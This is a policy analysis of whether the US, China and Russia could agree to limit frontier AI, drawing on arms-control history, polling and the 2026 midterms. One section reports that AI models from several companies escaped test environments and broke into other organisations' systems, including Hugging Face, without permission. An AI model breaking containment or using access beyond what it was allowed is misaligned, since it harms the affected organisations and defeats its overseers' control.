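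Most of these agreements restricted things the powers could do without, so they are weak evidence about a cap on frontier AI. Limits on long-range nuclear weapons are better evidence for optimists, because both superpowers valued those weapons highly. Such limits began in 1972, and when New START expired, the UN secretary-general said the world was without any for the first time in more than half a century. The limits survived deep hostility partly because each side had so many warheads that a few hidden ones wouldn't have changed the balance. An AI agreement would be as durable only if neither side could gain much from one forbidden model.

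### How long would an American promise last?

A president can reverse an executive agreement as easily as a predecessor made it. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Trump's presidency ends in January 2029, so he would be in office for less than two years after signing a deal in 2027. He might not honor it even for that long, since in 2025 he imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico despite a trade agreement he had signed with them in his first term.

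Senate approval would give an AI treaty only limited protection, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2, and Trump left the INF Treaty, which it had approved by 93 to 5. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, ended the defence treaty with Taiwan in the same way at the start of 1980, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or of two thirds of the Senate. It could protect an AI treaty in the same way, but no court has tested whether such a law is constitutional.

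An agreement's legal status has mattered less than whether each side still wanted its limits. The Senate never approved the 1979 SALT II agreement on nuclear missiles and bombers, but the United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed its limits until 1986.

China would have good reason not to make permanent concessions in return for a promise that the next president could cancel. MIRI's proposal to destroy chips would partly solve this problem if both countries did it, because the chips would stay destroyed even if the agreement ended, as the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty did. But destroying chips is among the largest concessions that either government could make.

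A shorter agreement would be easier to negotiate. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon showed that expecting a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay, since they may have to live with the terms for years. China would fight harder over its share of compute in a thirty-year treaty than in a two-year one. A two-year deal could renew automatically unless a government gave notice, so that it wouldn't lapse, as New START did, only because nobody had negotiated a replacement.

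## Could incidents or domestic politics change the powers' positions?

Frightening events have sometimes led hostile governments to sign agreements within months that they had refused for years. Most of those agreements, though, set up warning systems or imposed limits that required the governments to give up little. The AI incidents of summer 2026 have followed the same pattern so far. In November, American voters gave control of Congress to a party that wants stricter rules for AI companies, but only the president can negotiate with Beijing and Moscow.

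### What earlier shocks changed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline solved that problem the next year. The partial test ban also followed within ten months of the crisis, but negotiators had been working on a full ban since 1958 and couldn't agree on how many inspections each side would allow. In 1963 they left out underground tests, the hardest to detect from abroad, so they no longer needed inspectors. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

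The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities told the public nothing for more than two days. By then, monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions in Vienna. One obliges a state to notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, and the other arranges emergency help. The drafters could work quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Neither convention restricted how countries built or ran their reactors. A convention on reactor safety followed in 1994, but it relies on members reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

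Other shocks led to no limits. In 2001 Washington rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and it kept that position after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States a few months later, in the autumn. In May 2017 the WannaCry computer worm disrupted hospitals across England. The next month a UN expert group on cyber security, which included all three powers, failed to agree on a report.

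A shock can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Americans concluded that they had fallen behind and spent more on missiles and space. Fear is more likely to lead to restraint when both governments fear the same danger, as they did in the missile crisis, than when one fears the other's success, as the United States did after Sputnik.

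### The summer of 2026

Three American companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services. Anthropic's models reached the systems of three organisations during outside evaluations. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in its test setup gave it internet access.

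The US government responded mainly with voluntary measures. An executive order from June already allowed developers to share frontier models with officials before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September Trump announced plans for a federal AI force and an AI "czar" to lead it. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

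The accord does not limit what a company may train. The auditors may be its most useful part for an international agreement, because they could help Washington learn of an escaped agent in time to warn Beijing. That would work only if they told the government promptly. A company that disliked the arrangement could also leave the accord.

Beijing's response is harder to separate from what it was already doing. It updated its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, but both earlier editions also came out in September, so the new one was probably due. China's minister of state security called for faster work on AI risks while the incidents were in the news, so his call may owe more to them. In November, Putin said that AI agents were trying to get round restrictions. He may also have been referring to the incidents, but the only conclusion he drew was about Russian rules.

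### Did the incidents cause the September deal?

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, so it can't have prompted the agreement. Trade diplomacy is a better explanation. The two governments were already meeting regularly about tariffs and chips, Xi was due in Washington in September, and both leaders wanted something to announce.

The incidents probably help explain the channel. In May, Bessent talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the September summit, he focused on setting up a channel for incidents, and American officials proposed alerts for those that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Without the July events, the leaders would probably still have announced talks, but perhaps not the channel.

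There is little sign that the incidents changed either government's view of limits. Stan reports that after the summit Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two months later, Trump attacked AI regulation in Shenzhen. The most ambitious understanding since then is about human involvement in military decisions, which was not an issue in the summer's incidents.

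This isn't surprising, because the incidents were small compared with the missile crisis or Chernobyl. The best-known victim was an American company attacked by another American company's software, so neither government had to wonder whether the other was behind it, and Beijing could treat the attack as an American problem.

A worse incident might have more effect. Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that he expects AI errors that cost lives to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was talking about military AI, and he thinks governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an error could start or prolong a war. His prediction is plausible if both the United States and China recognise the error as an accident. But if an escaped Chinese AI agent shut down part of the American power grid and Washington took it for an attack, retaliation and tighter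 chip controls would be more likely.

Chernobyl also suggests that governments turn first to whatever text is ready. If a serious AI accident happened in 2027, they could quickly adopt rules on notification and testing, which officials and researchers have discussed in some detail. MIRI's draft treaty is ready too, but it would require far more of governments than the Vienna conventions did. They would have to be frightened enough to accept a cap and foreign inspectors.

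### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked people to choose among four paths for US companies. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The following week, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans.

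Public wariness of AI seems to predate the summer's incidents. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, little changed from March. The incidents may have made people feel more strongly about AI, or made politicians pay attention, without changing many minds.

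Some of the largest majorities come from questions that are easy to agree with. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled. Few people would object to an off switch, and respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement. The institute also campaigns for AI safety rules.

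In a more careful survey, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Majorities found the arguments against it convincing, including that enemies could gain the upper hand. In the end, 74% still supported the treaty, down from 81% in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties.

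Four months later the administration voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, even though the resolution contained no ban. The administration suffered no obvious political harm, so a large majority in a poll gives a president little reason to negotiate if few people base their vote on the issue.

Pollsters have asked much more about American rules than about limits that would also bind China. In September, according to El Balad, 81% of respondents put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, but 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in March 2025 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, and that a majority also wanted to slow China's AI development.

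A treaty that limited both countries would satisfy voters on both points. But in theory, strict American rules combined with tight export controls would too, and a politician could offer those without trusting Beijing. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that Americans are more worried about people using AI to harm others (52%) than about autonomous agents doing so (33%), which makes it easier to win public support for a deal to keep AI from terrorists than for a cap on training.

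### The new Congress

Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats flipped nine Senate seats, the most in a midterm since 1958, and will have a 56–44 majority from January, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. They had gained 42 House seats by the time the last Senate race was called.

AI was one of several causes of the midterm result. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* emphasises high prices and the war with Iran. The technology journalist Casey Newton also saw a backlash against AI companies, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). In Texas, for instance, Gina Hinojosa was elected governor after calling for a moratorium on new data centres. Newton counts at least 38 local jurisdictions that approved bans or restrictions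 on data centres. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts about 33 and points out that these voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so their votes give Congress little evidence of public support for an AI treaty with China.

Some Democrats want far more than local restrictions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is ten times MIRI's proposed cap, but still low enough to stop every leading American developer. During the pause, companies couldn't train or modify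 these systems or deploy unreleased ones. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose. But the American pause wouldn't depend on China doing anything. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy made a more cautious offer, promising not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. An unconditional pause would be stronger evidence of American sincerity, but it would give Beijing less reason to make concessions.

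Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Later in November she wrote that the work "can't wait until 2027", VOA reports. Republicans control Congress until January, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the work will have to wait until at least 2027. Democrats also disagree among themselves. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals ranging from federal safety standards to a charter for AI companies like the ones banks need.

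The Senate's rules matter as much as those disagreements.

| What Congress might try | What it needs | Republican senators needed, if every Democrat agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a treaty | A treaty from the president, and two thirds of the senators voting | 11 |
| Pass an ordinary bill over a filibuster | 60 senators, a House majority and the president's signature | 4 |
| Override a veto | Two thirds of each house | 11 |
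| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Control of committees | None |

The first step toward a treaty is missing, and only the president can take it. The Senate can't negotiate with China or vote on a treaty that he hasn't sent it. Senators can press a president to act, as 34 of them did in May 1963 when they sponsored a resolution for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and under water, but Kennedy already wanted a test ban.

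If Trump negotiated a treaty, the new majority might help him get it approved, but its support would not be automatic. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the three-way summit in Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment", according to The Korea Times. Some Democrats would probably distrust anything Trump had agreed with Xi. Trump could, however, persuade Republican senators to accept a deal that they would reject from a Democrat, and 11 of them would be enough if every Democrat voted for it.

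Losing Congress could also make Trump more eager for foreign deals, and he wouldn't need Democratic votes for an executive agreement or a joint statement. Analysts told The Korea Times that he went to Shenzhen hoping to improve his standing after the defeat. But the trip produced few tangible results, so the defeat has not yet led him to offer more.

Congress could have its most practical effect through domestic law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to the National Law Review. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A law like this would supply the reporting rules that the incident channel needs. Its inspectors and auditors would also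 learn how to check a frontier company, which would be useful if an agreement ever required such checks.

Forecasts differ on whether such a law will pass. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer expects a bill on frontier models to pass in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America. The National Law Review says comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident, but that bipartisan measures, including chip export controls, are more likely to pass. Controls written into law would be harder for a president to relax in a bargain with Beijing.

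### Money, and Trump's own supporters

Companies and investors who oppose strict rules spent heavily on the elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Mint's *US midterms 2026* cites CNBC reporting that technology billionaires and industry groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Republicans who supported large data centres. The spending gained them little in November. Candidates may now be less afraid of the industry's money, though its lobbyists can still try to influence the details of a bill.

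The industry is also divided over safety rules. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all called for more oversight than Trump wants, according to the Associated Press (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Several employees of leading companies went further and endorsed Sanders's bill. A company can want a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development and still fight a local ban on its data centres.

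Trump's supporters have been split over AI since at least July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from his budget bill. Technology investors around the president wanted the moratorium, while conservative populists saw it as a gift to Silicon Valley. In October 2025 Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026 ten House members from both parties cited the escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills.

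These divisions strengthen the case for domestic AI rules more than the case for a treaty. Bannon distrusts the technology companies, but he is also one of the Chinese Communist Party's fiercest critics, and many populists share both views. They might accept a pause in American AI development but still refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Trump would therefore have the most freedom to make a deal that his supporters could see as restraining China or terrorists. The America First Policy Institute has presented the idea of a deal in those terms.

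### What could change minds in Beijing and Moscow?

China has slowed the deployment of strategic technologies after accidents, including one abroad. It suspended approvals for new nuclear power plants five days after the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, and lifted the suspension in October 2012. After a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people and caused public anger in July 2011, the government cut train speeds and temporarily stopped approving new lines.

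These precedents are encouraging evidence that China might pause AI development, but weaker evidence that it would join a treaty. Beijing acted alone and chose when to pause and resume. It also had no reason to think a year's delay in building reactors would give a rival a decisive advantage. A serious accident at a Chinese AI company could well lead to a similar domestic pause, especially if it threatened the party's control. Beijing might then want the United States to accept the same restriction.

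In China, the pressure would have to come from inside the system. The security ministry could tell Xi that runaway AI agents threaten the state, and senior scientists could explain how. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably warn about lost customers and the American lead, but the party can overrule them more easily than Washington can overrule Google. Public anger occasionally matters too. In December 2022, within two weeks of street protests, the government abandoned most of the Covid restrictions it had defended for nearly three years.

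Few outsiders predicted the timing of that reversal, and a change in China's AI policy could be just as hard to foresee. Foreign observers can study speeches, regulations and the seating of officials at meetings, but they don't see the private reports that reach Xi or the arguments over them. They may not even hear about AI accidents in China. The incidents of summer 2026 became public because American companies disclosed them. Chinese rules require operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, not to the public, so a comparable escape from a laboratory in Hangzhou could change Chinese policy without anyone abroad knowing why.

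Outsiders know even less about Russia's internal debate on AI. Putin makes the important decisions, and the security services and the heads of state-controlled companies such as Sber are best placed to influence him. Russia is more likely to be a victim of a runaway frontier model than to build one. Putin fears foreign software, so he might well see such an incident as a Western attack, or as proof that Russia needs its own models.

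The closest precedent is discouraging. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The United States and Britain later attributed the malware to Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied responsibility. If the attribution is right, Russia lost control of its own weapon, which then damaged one of the country's most important companies. Western governments have since accused Russia of many more cyberattacks.
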